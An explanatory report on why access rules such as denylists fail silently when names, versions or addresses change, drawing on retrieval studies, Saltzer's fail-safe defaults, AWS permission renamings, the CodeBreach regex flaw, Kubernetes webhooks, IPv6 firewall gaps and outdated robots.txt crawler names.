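The birdwatcher will ask about a missing note, but nobody asks about the Kestrel mail, so the administrator hears mostly about the rule matching too much. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described the same problem in 1975, warning that mistakes that let people in can go unnoticed in normal use.

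Machine learning researchers call this one-sided feedback apple tasting, because you can only find out whether an apple is good by biting into it. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) describes a program that labels a series of items 0 or 1 and learns the correct label only when it answers 1. The mail server fits this model if 1 means "hold", since a reviewer reads each held message and nobody reads the others. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the program's history shows a star instead of the true label each time it answered 0.

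*Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves that a program can learn from apple-tasting feedback anything it can learn in the easiest standard setting, where it sees the correct label every time. With apple-tasting feedback, it sees the label only when it answers 1, so it has to give that answer often enough to discover its mistakes. An ordinary mail rule never holds a message just to find out what is in it.

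People who manage rules seem to concentrate on the errors they hear about. For *Alert Alchemy* (2023), Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues interviewed 17 professionals at nine organisations about their network monitoring rules. When discussing how well a rule performs, all 17 mentioned the number of alerts it raises and 16 mentioned false alarms, but only three brought up missed attacks as a main concern. One of those three worked in incident response, where people soon have to deal with the attacks that rules miss. Seven of the 17 worked for the same company, so the exact proportions don't mean much. But the researchers also found "barely any feedback loop" for missed attacks at these organisations, which would explain why so few people brought them up.

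People quickly notice the opposite error, when a rule matches too much. In one example from the interviews, a supplier wrote a rule that raised an alert on any use of an outdated file-sharing protocol, which many companies still used legitimately. When one security company installed the rule, an employee said the flood of alerts "broke everything".

To avoid such floods, the same company tries out new rules on the traffic of several of its largest customers. If a rule raises no alerts there, the team assumes it is probably well written and puts it into use. This is a sensible test for false alarms, but a rule with a typo that stops it from ever matching anything would also pass. Testing for missed attacks is harder because there may be no attack during the trial.

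Administrators usually respond to complaints by narrowing the rule. Suppose the mail server holds 100 messages a week for containing "Bluebird", 60 about the project and 40 about birds. The administrator then changes the rule to require the word "design" as well. The server now holds 45 messages a week, 42 of them about the project, so another 18 project messages leave the company unread. But the share of held messages that are about the project has risen from 60% to 93%, the reviewers have less than half as much to read, and the birdwatchers complain less.

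*Ruling the Rules* found similar pressures at the company it studied, where rule writers revised their rules either when they had no other work planned or when a rule raised more alerts than the analysts would accept. Their two main reasons for changing a rule were to reduce alerts by making it more specific and to respond to changes in the attacks.

The professionals in *Alert Alchemy* knew that narrower rules can miss threats. One said that "sometimes we get too strict and you don't see things". They also accepted more false alarms when a threat was new or especially severe. Administrators may not be able to tune rules carefully when they come built into a supplier's product. Markovic reports that security teams can't see or edit the logic of such rules, so they must either tolerate a noisy rule or suppress it and miss the threats it would have caught.

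Missed matches do sometimes lead to complaints. A person who receives an abusive message that a filter should have stopped may report it, and a company may eventually discover that a competitor has its designs. But such a discovery can come months later, and somebody then has to trace the harm back to the rule, whereas a wrongly held message can be traced directly to the rule that held it.

### Lawyers who thought they had found three quarters

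Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested whether people notice missed matches when they are actively looking for them. The participants were lawyers defending a company in a large lawsuit, so they had good reason to want a complete search. They searched nearly 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages, using IBM's STAIRS program, which could find any document that contained a given word or combination of words.

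The two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew both the case and the program turned these into searches. The lawyers judged the documents that came back and could ask for as many further searches as they liked. They had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents, and each request ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the search had met this standard.

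Blair and Maron then estimated recall for 40 of the requests, and used the other 11 to check their methods. To estimate recall, they had to find relevant documents that the searches had missed. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents in the database were relevant, so a random sample of the whole database would have had to be enormous. Instead, they took random samples from parts of the unretrieved material that they expected to be rich in relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that the documents hadn't come from their own searches.

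This method gives an upper limit on recall. If a search found 20 relevant documents and the samples suggest there are 80 more in the chosen parts, recall is at most 20/100, or 20%. Any relevant documents elsewhere in the database would lower it.

On average, the searches found 20% of the relevant documents, but the lawyers believed they had found over 75%. The share ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%, so only the best search met their standard. An average of 79% of the documents each search found were relevant. The lawyers saw only the documents that were found, which gave them a good impression of the search.

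Recall was low mainly because people had written about the same things in different words. For a request about an accident, the paralegals searched for "accident" together with the relevant names. Critics did call it an accident, but people who might have been to blame wrote of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting on the subject began, "We all know why we're here". The searches also missed documents with misspellings such as "guage". For another request, the paralegals had used three key terms, and the researchers later found 26 more that led to relevant documents.

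The researchers found that documents in the database used different names for the same thing. Some called it "trap correction", while others called it the "wire warp" or the "shunt correction system". Its inventor called it the "Roman circle method", and people who had tested it in another city called it the "air truck". The researchers gave up after more than 40 hours of searching, with no reason to think that they had found every name.

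The searchers also narrowed their own searches, much as administrators narrow a noisy rule. A single common word could bring back over 10,000 documents, more than anyone could read, so they required additional words. Blair and Maron point out what this does to recall. If a share p of the relevant documents contains one word and a share q contains another, and the two occur independently, a search that requires both finds only p × q of them. By the same reasoning, if a search requires five words and each occurs in 70% of the relevant documents, recall is

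0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

or 17%. Words on the same subject tend to occur together, so the real loss is often smaller, but each added word can only reduce the number of documents found.

Blair and Maron argue that the lawyers didn't suspect anything was missing because people are much better at recognising a document than at remembering that it exists. The lawyers judged the same documents almost identically when they saw them twice, but nobody could remember 350,000 pages well enough to notice what was missing. Blair and Maron also tested whether the lawyers were mistaking a high share of relevant results for a complete search. Searches that satisfied a lawyer at the first attempt had a higher share, 85% against 79% overall, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

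To test whether the paralegals had searched badly, the researchers had the lawyers repeat five of the searches. Average recall rose from 10.7% to 15.2%, again not a significant difference. Blair and Maron accept that some combination of words would have found almost any set of documents, but they compare the program to a combination lock whose maker tells the customer to work out the combination.

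Earlier experiments had given much better results, but on collections of fewer than a thousand documents. The computer scientist Gerard Salton, who had run one of them, objected to the wider conclusion that some readers drew about automatic systems. He argued that the available studies did not show human indexing, in which people assign subject terms to each document, to be any better (Salton, 1986). His argument does not change the gap between what the lawyers believed they had found and what they had found. Ten years after the experiment, Blair (1996), in *STAIRS redux*, defended its method of estimating recall and noted that researchers still cited the experiment frequently.

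The 20% figure comes from a single lawsuit and is more than 40 years old, so it is weak evidence about the recall of any particular rule today. Modern search tools can correct spelling and recognise many synonyms. The lawyers' overconfidence is more likely to apply today, because an administrator who reviews only a rule's alerts also sees only what matched. The study that revealed this overconfidence took eight people six months and cost almost half a million dollars.

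## Do allowlists fail differently from denylists?

In the two mail examples, staff soon complained when the allowlist stopped matching, but nobody complained when the denylist did. Jerome Saltzer of MIT described this difference half a century ago and concluded that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it.

Saltzer (1974), in *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, explained how Multics, a multi-user computer system, controlled who could use which files. The system's first design principle was to base protection on "permission rather than exclusion", so nobody could open a file until a rule allowed it.

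Saltzer gave two reasons for refusing access by default. First, the designers of a large system will fail to think about some files, and the default keeps those files closed. Second, a faulty mechanism for granting access tends to refuse it, a safe failure that people quickly detect, while a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let them in, "a failure which may go unnoticed".

Saltzer and Schroeder restated the principle in 1975 as "fail-safe defaults". Massacci's *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security* reprints their version, which credits the idea to E. Glaser in 1965. When a file is mistakenly left accessible, the mistake goes unnoticed because people doing their ordinary work rarely try to open files they have no right to.

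AWS's *CVE-2026-16584* (2026) describes a recent fault of this kind in a server that lets AI assistants run commands on a customer's AWS account. The customer can write a policy that forbids certain operations, and when the server starts, it loads the data it needs to enforce the policy. If loading failed, the server kept running and skipped the policy check on every request until someone restarted it. If the server had needed the same data to grant permission, it would have refused every command, and the customer would have noticed at once.

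### An exclusion rule in Multics

Multics did not follow the principle everywhere. Each file had an access list whose entries could name a person, a project or both. In one of Saltzer's examples, one entry lets everyone on the Inventory project read and change a file, while another denies access to Smith, who works on that project. Multics applied the first matching entry and put entries for named people at the top, so it refused Smith and admitted the rest of the project.

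Saltzer admitted in a footnote that letting users give a whole project access but exclude one member, Smith, violated the principle of basing access on permission rather than exclusion "because of the risk of undetected errors". He called the alternative, listing every member except Smith, clumsy.

Suppose Smith changes surname and the administrator registers the new name, Smythe. The entry that denied Smith access matches nobody, but the entry for the Inventory project still matches Smythe, who can now read and change the file. If the administrator instead renames the project "Stock", neither entry matches, so Multics denies access to everyone on the project, and someone will soon ask why.

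A typing error in Smith's name would have the same effect as the change of surname. Multics at first checked whether the person in a new entry existed, which would have caught many such errors. The developers dropped the check because it compromised privacy. Anyone could type a name and learn from the error message whether that person was a registered user.

### Missed matches and excess matches

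Saltzer's argument about mistakes holds for missed matches. For excess matches, the results are the other way round, as the two mail servers show.

| | Missed match | Excess match |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Noisy: the server holds mail with the new label "open", and staff complain | Silent: the server releases mail labeled "non-public", and nobody complains |
| Denylist | Silent: the server sends the Kestrel mail, and nobody complains | Noisy: the server holds a note about a bluebird, and the birdwatcher complains |

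Whether an allowlist or a denylist fails more quietly therefore depends on whether missed or excess matches are more common.

When names, encodings or wording change, a pattern is more likely to miss something it should match than to match something it shouldn't, because it usually covers a tiny share of all possible forms. An exact rule for "bluebird" matches one of the roughly 209 billion (26⁸) strings of eight letters. Almost any new name for the project will fall outside the pattern, and an unrelated project is very unlikely to take a name inside it. People don't choose names at random, and a looser pattern covers more of them, but the imbalance remains large for most rules. An allowlist and a denylist are about equally likely to stop matching after a renaming, but the denylist does more damage because it lets the renamed item through without anyone noticing.

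Even a wrongful refusal gets noticed only if someone wants what was refused. If a rule that admits an outside auditor every March breaks in April, eleven months may pass before anyone complains. A program that collects data overnight may be refused every night and write the error to a log that nobody reads. These failures can do harm, but they don't let the wrong person in.

A complaint is also more useful if it leads to the right rule. In January, AWS (2026) began identifying the responsible policy in the error message a user receives after a refusal. Earlier messages gave only the type of policy, so a customer with several of that type had to work out which one to fix. This change can't help with a deny rule that has stopped matching, because the user gets no error message.

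The words "allow" and "deny" in a rule don't always show whether it is an allowlist or a denylist. In *Is there a list of APIs for all AWS Services*, David asked other AWS users how to keep rules up to date when AWS's web firewall alone already used three name prefixes. One reply suggested denying every service that isn't on an approved list, which is an allowlist written as a deny rule and would block a future "waf3" from the start. AWS's *Unlock new possibilities* explains that organisation-wide policies now also accept allow rules of the form "everything except these", which work as denylists. An administrator can tell which type a rule is by checking whether it permits or blocks an item that nobody has thought of.

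### How one renaming affected both types

In 2023, AWS renamed the permissions that control its billing pages. Customers had used the old names in both allow and deny rules, so we can compare how the change affected each.

According to AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies*, a request goes through three steps:

- If any deny rule matches the request, AWS refuses it, even if an allow rule also matches.
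- If no deny rule matches but an allow rule does, AWS permits it.
- If nothing matches, AWS refuses it.

The old names began with `aws-portal`. One of them, `aws-portal:ViewBilling`, gave access to many pages, including budgets, tax settings and payment methods. Customers wanted finer control, and AWS (2023) explained that the new names would allow a company to let a developer see budgets but not bills. A sample policy from AWS replaces `aws-portal:ViewBilling` with 16 new entries, such as `billing:Get*` and `payments:List*`, where the asterisk stands for any ending.

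The Scale Factory, a cloud consultancy, explained in its guide *AWS access changes to billing and accounts* (2023) that rules still using the old names after the final deadline would no longer count "to either grant or deny access".

Two of AWS's example rules illustrate the effect. One allows `aws-portal:ViewBilling`, and the other denies `aws-portal:*`, which covers every permission with the old prefix. Suppose an accountant has the allow rule. A contractor has a general rule that permits everything on the company's account, plus the deny rule to block access to the billing pages.

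Before the change, the accountant can open the bills because the allow rule matches, but the contractor can't because the deny rule matches and overrides the general permission.

After the change, AWS checks requests for the same pages against the new names. The accountant's allow rule no longer matches, so AWS refuses the request by default. The accountant gets an error message and calls the administrator. The contractor's deny rule no longer matches either, but the general permission covers every name, including the new ones, so the contractor can now open the bills and nobody gets an error message.

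If the contractor had no general permission, the default would block access to the bills even with the deny rule broken, but then the deny rule would be unnecessary. A deny rule matters only where another rule would permit the request, so if it fails there, the request goes through. AWS's examples include this combination of a broad permission and a deny rule, under a heading about allowing full access to its services but denying access to billing.

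Many policies contain both types of rule. In *Retirement of IAM actions*, a thread on AWS's question-and-answer site, a customer asked for help translating a policy that allowed all viewing permissions and denied those for account settings. If the customer had done nothing, both rules would have stopped working, and users with no other permissions would have lost access to every page. The users would then have complained about the missing bills, and a hurried administrator might have rewritten only the allow rule. If the new rule covered account settings, it would have given users access to those pages for the first time.

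AWS first set a deadline of 6 July 2023, then postponed it to 11 December because, according to The Scale Factory, many customers hadn't switched in time. In May of the following year, AWS (2024) introduced another migration tool for customers who still hadn't moved. DoiT's *Update access permissions for AWS Billing, Cost Management, and Account Consoles* reproduces the title of AWS's reminder, which asked customers to update their policies "for continued access". That phrase describes the risk to the accountant well, but the company with the contractor was about to have the opposite problem, too much access, which the title didn't mention.

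AWS also provided a tool for finding policies that used the old names, but AWS's *How to use the affected policies tool* states that the tool leaves out service control policies, which apply across a whole organisation. These policies can't grant permissions and only limit what other policies may grant. AWS explains that an organisation starts with one that permits everything, and customers then add others that deny particular services or actions. The tool therefore left out a type of policy that companies mainly use to deny access.

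The last step in the instructions is to refresh the tool and confirm that it lists no more affected policies. But the tool would miss an outdated organisation-wide deny rule, so an organisation with one could get the same clean result as an organisation with nothing left to fix. AWS told customers in its announcement to check organisation-wide policies separately, and it offered scripts that searched for all the affected types.

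Some old rules may have kept working after the December deadline. The Scale Factory described the plan a month before it took effect, and an AWS reference page still lists the old names among those that can grant or deny access. Either some accounts kept using them or the page is out of date.

Neither AWS nor The Scale Factory reports that anyone read bills because of an outdated deny rule. This is only weak evidence that nobody did, because a contractor who opened a billing page would have looked like any other user with permission.

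### An allowlist that admitted strangers

Allowlists can also fail silently, by matching more than they were meant to. In 2025, one such failure exposed some of AWS's most widely used software. Wiz's *CodeBreach* describes how the cloud security company's researchers found it.

AWS keeps many of its open-source projects on GitHub, where anyone can propose a change to a project's code. A service called CodeBuild can automatically build and test the proposed version. This runs a stranger's code on a machine that by default holds the credentials CodeBuild uses to work on the project, and malicious code can steal them. The owners of four AWS projects had therefore used an allowlist of GitHub account numbers to restrict automatic builds to people they trusted.

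The filter looked like a list of account numbers but was a regular expression. Its owners separated the numbers with vertical bars, which mean "or", and left out the anchors at either end. A pattern such as `123456|234567` matches any account number that contains either number, so it would admit account 987123456 as well as the two approved ones.

This was dangerous because GitHub's account numbers had grown longer. GitHub numbers its accounts in sequence. Accounts from 2008 have five digits, recent ones have nine, and the trusted developers on these projects had six or seven. As the sequence advances, the last six digits run through every possible combination once per million accounts. Wiz estimated that GitHub creates about 200,000 new numbers a day, so a number that ends in a given six-digit string comes up every

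1,000,000 / 200,000 = 5 days

The same calculation gives 50 days for a seven-digit string. If every account number had nine digits, a nine-digit pattern could match only the identical number, so the missing anchors would have made no difference.

The pattern had always matched longer account numbers, but this did no harm until GitHub began to assign them. None of the trusted accounts had changed its name or number, so this was not representation drift in the usual sense. A rule can therefore become too broad even when neither the rule nor the list of approved items has changed.

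The researchers still had to get the right account number while other people were creating about two accounts a second. They tracked the sequence until it was about 100 short of their target, then registered 200 automated accounts at once. One received the number 226755743, which contained a trusted developer's number. They got a matching number for each of the four projects.

The researchers tried to take over only one project, a library that programmers use to work with AWS from JavaScript. They proposed a genuine bug fix with hidden code that sent them the project's credentials when CodeBuild ran it. The credentials let them make themselves administrators of the project. They stopped there and reported the problem, but an attacker could have slipped malicious code into one of the library's weekly releases. Wiz estimates that 66% of cloud environments contain the library, and AWS's own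 web console uses it too.

The takeover produced no refusal for anyone to complain about, because the filter found a match and the build started as it would for a trusted developer. Wiz discovered the mistake because the projects displayed their filter settings on a public page, where a researcher noticed the vertical bars.

Wiz reported the flaw to AWS on 25 August 2025, and AWS added the anchors two days later. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026), published in January, attributes the problem to the settings of the four projects and not to CodeBuild itself. AWS also searched its logs and found that nobody else had used the flaw, but it did so only after Wiz had shown it what to look for.

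CodeBuild can also use the same field to exclude people. An example in AWS's *GitHub webhook events* starts a build for changes to the main branch unless they come from account 12345. Its pattern has no anchors either, so it would also exclude account 9123456. If the owner of that account proposed a change, they would see that no build had started and might ask why. The missing anchors make the pattern match too many accounts in both cases, but only the allowlist lets a stranger in without anyone noticing.

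### When refusing access is dangerous

Saltzer assumed that a wrongful refusal is safe. Massacci argues that this depends on an unstated assumption that people use the system to get information. Suppose Alice can read one file and asks for another. If the system wrongly refuses, she is no worse off than before.

Software now also controls heating systems, cars and aircraft. When such a system rejects a request for control, the machine keeps doing what it was doing, which may be what the person was trying to stop.

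In Massacci's first example, an attack cut off the internet connection of a heating system in Lappeenranta, Finland. The heating controllers kept trying to restore the connection by restarting, until the heating shut down. After a freezing week, people fixed the system by disconnecting it by hand and reconnecting it behind a firewall. Massacci asks what would have happened if the software had refused manual access.

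The other example is the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 Max on 10 March 2019. The pilots tried to override software that was pushing the nose down because of a faulty sensor, but nine seconds later the software pushed it down again. Massacci compares this to a computer that refuses a user's request for administrator rights.

Both examples support the general claim that refusing control can be dangerous, which is enough to show that "refuse by default" isn't a safe rule for every machine. But neither involves an allowlist that stopped matching. The Finnish controllers did not refuse anyone, and the aircraft's software acted on a false reading without consulting a list of permissions.

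They are consistent with Saltzer's claim that people notice refusals, since the pilots noticed at once. But a pilot may have only seconds to act, and these pilots had no time to get the software changed. A noisy failure is better than a silent one only if someone can correct it before it does serious harm, as when an accountant can wait an hour for a bill.

Permitting everything by default doesn't always work either. Massacci imagines a pilot on the ground who could take over a troubled aircraft by satellite, but a terrorist might try to do the same. A US government catalogue of security measures requires organisations to choose whether a system fails open or closed, but Massacci complains that it doesn't explain how to choose.

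### The cost of refusing harmless things

For ordinary information systems, the choice is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let p be the share of unmatched items that are harmful, h the cost of permitting a harmful one and r the cost of refusing a harmless one. Permitting unmatched items costs p × h per item on average, and refusing them costs (1 − p) × r. Refusal is cheaper when

h / r > (1 − p) / p

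If one unmatched email in 1,000 contains a secret, holding all unmatched mail delays 999 harmless messages for each leak it prevents. A company should do this only if leaking a secret is more than 999 times as bad as delaying a harmless message. Many companies would decide that it isn't, and would choose a denylist for mail even though they know it will miss some secrets.

This calculation changes when one kind of error goes unnoticed for longer than the other. Suppose the same error repeats every day until someone corrects it. Staff report a wrongful refusal after one day, but nobody discovers a wrongful permission for 200 days. Each harmful item then counts 200 times and each harmless one once, so the threshold falls from 999 to about 5. A company that compares single errors will therefore underestimate the value of an allowlist.

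AWS's *Identity Guide* recommends deny rules for most organisation-wide policies. It warns that switching an existing organisation to an allowlist can have unintended consequences, because the change takes effect immediately and the list has to include every service in use. An administrator who removes the default policy before adding a replacement blocks all access to AWS services.

Deny rules need less maintenance than allowlists because, as AWS points out, customers don't have to update them when AWS adds a service. This is also the weakness that Saltzer described, because the rules automatically permit a new service, even one the company would have wanted to forbid. With an allowlist, as AWS's *SCP evaluation* explains, a new service stays blocked until an administrator adds it.

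AWS's better argument for deny rules is that allow rules can undermine one another. An allow rule for budgets doesn't limit a group to budgets if another rule lets the group see everything in billing. Adding an allow rule can only expand access, so an administrator has to read all of them to find out what is blocked. A deny rule applies whatever the other rules permit. This makes deny rules safer when colleagues keep adding permissions, although allow rules are safer when names change.

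### How allowlists grow

Saltzer warned that if a single administrator has to make too many decisions, users develop habits that bypass the administrator and may weaken protection. For this reason, Multics let individual users control access to their own files. In the mail example, an employee whose message is stuck might send it from a private account, where no rule checks it.

More often, the administrator gives in and adds an entry to the list. Each addition is usually reasonable, but nobody complains about an entry that is no longer needed, so the list keeps growing. Administrators of denylists also end up permitting more when complaints about false alarms lead them to narrow a rule. Developers who have to approve an AI coding agent's commands one at a time have a similar reason to approve whole groups of them.

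Wildcards make an allowlist turn into a denylist faster. AWS limits the length of an organisation-wide policy and suggests saving space by replacing several permissions that begin with the same letters with one entry that ends in an asterisk. But an entry such as `billing:Get*` also permits any action beginning with those letters that AWS adds later. The next step is `billing:*`, and the last is `*`, which permits everything. An administrator who then wants to block something has to write a deny rule, so the policy works as a denylist even if the company still calls it an allowlist.

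Usage records can slow this growth. AWS recommends checking when people last used each service and removing those that nobody needs. This check finds unused entries, but not entries that the wrong people use every day.

AWS suggests that companies combine the two types, with an allowlist of approved services for the whole organisation and deny rules for particular actions within them. In the billing change, this would have only partly protected the company with the contractor. AWS introduced four new prefixes, including `invoicing` and `payments`, which would not have been on an existing allowlist, so the contractor could not have opened the pages they covered even after the old deny rule stopped matching. But AWS also put some of the new permissions under existing prefixes, such as `billing` and `tax`. If the company had approved those prefixes with a wildcard, the contractor could have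 opened the bills.

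## What happens to access rules when names and interfaces change?

When AWS renamed its billing permissions, it announced a date when the old names would stop working. Often, though, the old name or route stays in use after a new one is added. A rule that matches only the old form still passes any test that uses that form, but it doesn't apply to people who use the new one.

### Several versions of one interface

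Kubernetes runs software on clusters of machines. Users control a cluster by sending requests to its API server, which stores descriptions of what should be running. One kind of description, a Deployment, specifies a program and how many copies of it to run.

An administrator can have the server send requests to an outside check, called an admission webhook, before carrying them out. A company might use one to reject programs from unapproved sources. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, each check has rules that list which requests the server should send to it. Requests that match none of the rules skip the check.

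These rules identify an object partly by the version of the interface that the request uses. Kubernetes' developers revise the interface and keep older versions available for a while. *KEP-492* (2019), a Kubernetes design document, lists four versions through which a user could change the same Deployment: `apps/v1`, `apps/v1beta2`, `apps/v1beta1` and `extensions/v1beta1`.

Suppose the company's rule lists only `apps/v1`. The check rejects an unapproved program submitted through `apps/v1`. But if someone submits the same program through `extensions/v1beta1`, the request matches no rule, so the server starts the program without running the check.

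By default, Kubernetes rejects a request if a check crashes or takes too long to answer, but only if the request matches a rule. Kubernetes also counts the requests each check rejects, but a request that skips the check leaves that count unchanged, just as one that passes does.

An upgrade that adds a new version of the interface can create this gap. The developers wrote that administrators could update every check at every upgrade, but that this was "easy to forget to do, or to do incorrectly". Updated checks from outside suppliers might also take a long time to arrive. The developers proposed a remedy in a set of changes based on user feedback.

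The API server could already convert a Deployment from one version to another, so the developers used this ability in a new matching setting with two values. Under "Exact", the server calls a check only if the request uses a version that the rule lists. Under "Equivalent", it also calls the check if the request uses another version that gives access to the same data. A request through `extensions/v1beta1` then matches a rule for `apps/v1`, and the server converts the object to `apps/v1` before sending it to the check. It also sends the version the request originally used, in case the check treats newer versions differently.

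Some checks target a single version on purpose, and the developers kept "Exact" as the default in the existing configuration format "for safety". They made "Equivalent" the default in the next format, and Kubernetes now recommends it because checks keep working when an upgrade adds a version. SUSE's *Custom Resource Definitions (CRD)* describes the same setting in SUSE's own policy software for Kubernetes, where the default is also "Equivalent".

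The repair works only while the server still supports the version in the rule. Kubernetes removed `extensions/v1beta1` Deployments in release 1.16, and the server doesn't treat a removed version as equivalent to the remaining ones, so a rule that lists only that version no longer matches any Deployments. Kubernetes therefore advises administrators to list stable versions.

Equivalent matching also doesn't cover changes made through separate parts of the interface, such as `deployments/scale`, which users can use to change the number of copies. Even a rule that uses an asterisk to cover all resources leaves out such parts. Administrators can also limit a check to objects with a certain label, but Kubernetes warns against this for compulsory checks because users can avoid them by setting the labels themselves.

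### Two addresses for one machine

Each packet on the internet carries the numerical address of its destination. The older addressing scheme, IPv4, has only about four billion addresses, so networks have been adding a newer one, IPv6, which has far more. Many machines now have both kinds of address. A firewall rule that blocks outsiders from a machine's IPv4 address doesn't match packets sent to its IPv6 address.

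In *Don't Forget to Lock the Back Door!*, Czyz, Luckie and colleagues (2016) measured how often this leaves a machine open. They used the internet's public directory of names to find about 25,000 routers and 520,000 servers with both IPv4 and IPv6 addresses. They included only machines that answered a test message over both protocols, so they wouldn't mistake a disconnected machine for a protected one. In February and April 2015, they tried to reach common services on each machine, once over IPv4 and once over IPv6.

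| | Routers | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| At least one service reachable over IPv6 but not IPv4 | 26% | 26% |
| At least one service reachable over IPv4 but not IPv6 | 18% | 17% |

The researchers also compared details such as encryption keys to test whether each pair of addresses led to the same machine. Among machines that gave enough information, the details matched for 96% of routers and 97% of servers. Only 7% of routers gave enough information, so this check is much stronger for servers.

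On routers, the largest differences were in services administrators use to control equipment. SSH and Telnet, which let people log in remotely, were each more than twice as likely to be reachable over IPv6 as over IPv4. SNMP, which reports a device's condition and can sometimes change its settings, was almost four times as likely. Ordinary web pages showed little difference.

A single European hosting company accounts for roughly two thirds of the servers behind the 26% figure, which makes the figure less alarming. The company ran about 92,000 servers whose encrypted web service was reachable only over IPv6. It didn't reply to the researchers, so its reasons are unknown. SSH is a better guide to accidental exposure, with about 20,000 servers reachable only over IPv6 and 6,500 only over IPv4.

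A scan from outside can't show whether an administrator left a service open on purpose. Czyz and colleagues therefore wrote to 16 networks where they had contacts. Twelve replied, and all twelve said the difference was unintentional. Ten immediately began to fix it. The networks weren't a random sample, but they included internet providers, universities and hosting companies. They had not corrected the problem until outsiders told them about it.

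The operators' explanations involved ordinary maintenance. One had secured its routers by following examples written for IPv4 and had never added the matching IPv6 settings. Another had a security standard for IPv6 but hadn't applied it to one device that was originally IPv4-only and gained IPv6 later. Its administrators' firewall tool had no IPv6 option, so they had to do much of the work by hand.

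The gaps also tended to affect whole networks. For each service, on average at least 90% of the machines in a network had the same pattern of access over the two schemes. This suggests that the gaps came more from missing policies than from mistakes on individual machines.

### A protection that nobody wrote down

In homes, the IPv4 protection that goes missing under IPv6 was often a side effect of network address translation (NAT). Most home routers use NAT to let all the household's devices share one public IPv4 address. When an outsider tries to connect, the router drops the packet unless the owner has set up a rule for which device should receive it. NAT therefore works like an allowlist that starts out empty. With IPv6, each device can have its own public address, so the router no longer needs NAT, and outsiders can reach the devices unless the router has a working firewall.

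For *Where Have All the Firewalls Gone?*, Rye, Levin and Beverly (2025) scanned millions of home and small-office networks over IPv6. They received replies from 14.9 million addresses inside these networks, of which 2.8 million offered at least one of the services they tested. Many of the 14.9 million addresses belong to the router itself rather than a device behind it. Where the researchers could compare distances, 65% of the inside addresses were exactly as far away as the router's outer address.

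Printers are a cleaner test because they are clearly separate devices. The researchers reached 45,129 HP printers over IPv6. After removing decoys and duplicates, they found only 4,130 worldwide that were reachable over IPv4, using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. The IPv6 count is probably far too low, because they tried only the first ten addresses in each block. They measured which devices an attacker could contact and did not try to break into any.

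Their IPv4 scans drew several requests to stop and warnings that their own machines were infected, some within four minutes of the scans starting. The same kinds of scan over IPv6 produced no alerts. Rye and colleagues ask whether operators watch IPv6 traffic less closely. The evidence fits that explanation but doesn't settle the question, because the IPv6 scans went only to homes and small offices, which are less likely to have anyone watching.

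The same gap affects people who use a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's address by sending traffic through the VPN company's servers. If the VPN handles only IPv4 and doesn't switch IPv6 off, the user's IPv6 traffic goes directly to its destination and reveals their real address. Web pages load as usual, so the user has no reason to suspect a leak.

Cho and Heidemann (2025), in *Smoothing Rough Edges of IPv6 in VPNs*, studied a month of visits to a website that shows people their IP address. On average, 6.5% of sessions through IPv4-only VPNs exposed an IPv6 address, compared with 2.9% for VPNs that support both IPv4 and IPv6. Twelve VPNs that earlier researchers had classified as safe after installing them on test machines leaked for at least 5% of their users in the new data. Some of those users may have changed their settings, and people who visit such a website are often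 investigating a network problem, so the rates may not apply to VPN users in general.

### Websites that turned away retired crawlers

Crawlers are programs that visit websites and copy their pages, for example to build a search index or train AI models. A website's owner can publish a file called robots.txt that names crawlers and lists the pages they shouldn't copy. Each crawler is supposed to read the file, look for its own name and follow the instructions. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) call the system "voluntary (and non-enforceable)" in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*. A crawler that ignores the file can still copy the pages.

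Even a crawler that obeys robots.txt follows only the rules addressed to it by name or to all crawlers. 404 Media's *Websites are Blocking the Wrong AI Scrapers* (July 2024) reported that hundreds of websites, including those of Reuters and Condé Nast, were blocking two crawlers that Anthropic no longer used, "anthropic-ai" and "Claude-Web", but had not listed its current crawler, ClaudeBot. Many owners had apparently copied an old list from another site.

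The problem came to light when researchers at the Data Provenance Initiative examined the robots.txt files of about 14,000 websites for *Consent in Crisis* (2024), a study of how websites restrict AI companies. They found "anthropic-ai" in 260 files, 229 of which barred it from the whole site, but ClaudeBot in only 45. So at least 184 sites barred the old name without mentioning the new one. A few of these may still have covered ClaudeBot with an instruction to all crawlers.

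A website's log would have been little help, because it would list no pages copied by "anthropic-ai" whether that crawler was obeying the file or had been retired. The log would list ClaudeBot's visits, but only an owner who already knew that name would connect them with the rule. Some owners noticed crawlers because they visited so often. According to 404 Media, the repair site iFixit said Anthropic's crawlers had visited it nearly a million times in one day.

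Even experts had trouble finding out which names were real. Anthropic told the Data Provenance Initiative that the two older names weren't its own, then told 404 Media that they were former crawlers. The operator of Dark Visitors, a service that tracks crawlers, had seen Claude-Web on a test site as recently as 12 July. Some newspapers owned by News Corp barred "Perplexity-ai", although the AI company Perplexity calls its crawler "PerplexityBot". An extra line barring a crawler that doesn't exist does no harm in itself, as one security executive argued, but a site owner who thinks the name is correct may not look for the real one.

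After the report appeared, Anthropic said it had configured ClaudeBot to follow instructions written for either of the old names. This resembles equivalent matching in Kubernetes, and it made every outdated file effective without any work by the owners. Anthropic could do this because it knew its own former names. But the fix depends on the company that the rule is meant to restrict, and it does not cover crawlers from other companies, such as Apple and Meta, which had each introduced a new name within the previous few weeks.

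Old crawler names remain common in access rules. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) examined the million most visited websites in August and September 2025 and found that 9.1% barred ClaudeBot from the whole site and 6.1% barred Claude-Web. Anthropic had said more than a year earlier that Claude-Web was no longer in use, yet the paper also listed it as an active crawler. By then more sites barred ClaudeBot than Claude-Web, so many owners had adopted the new name, but these totals don't show how many sites still barred only the old one.

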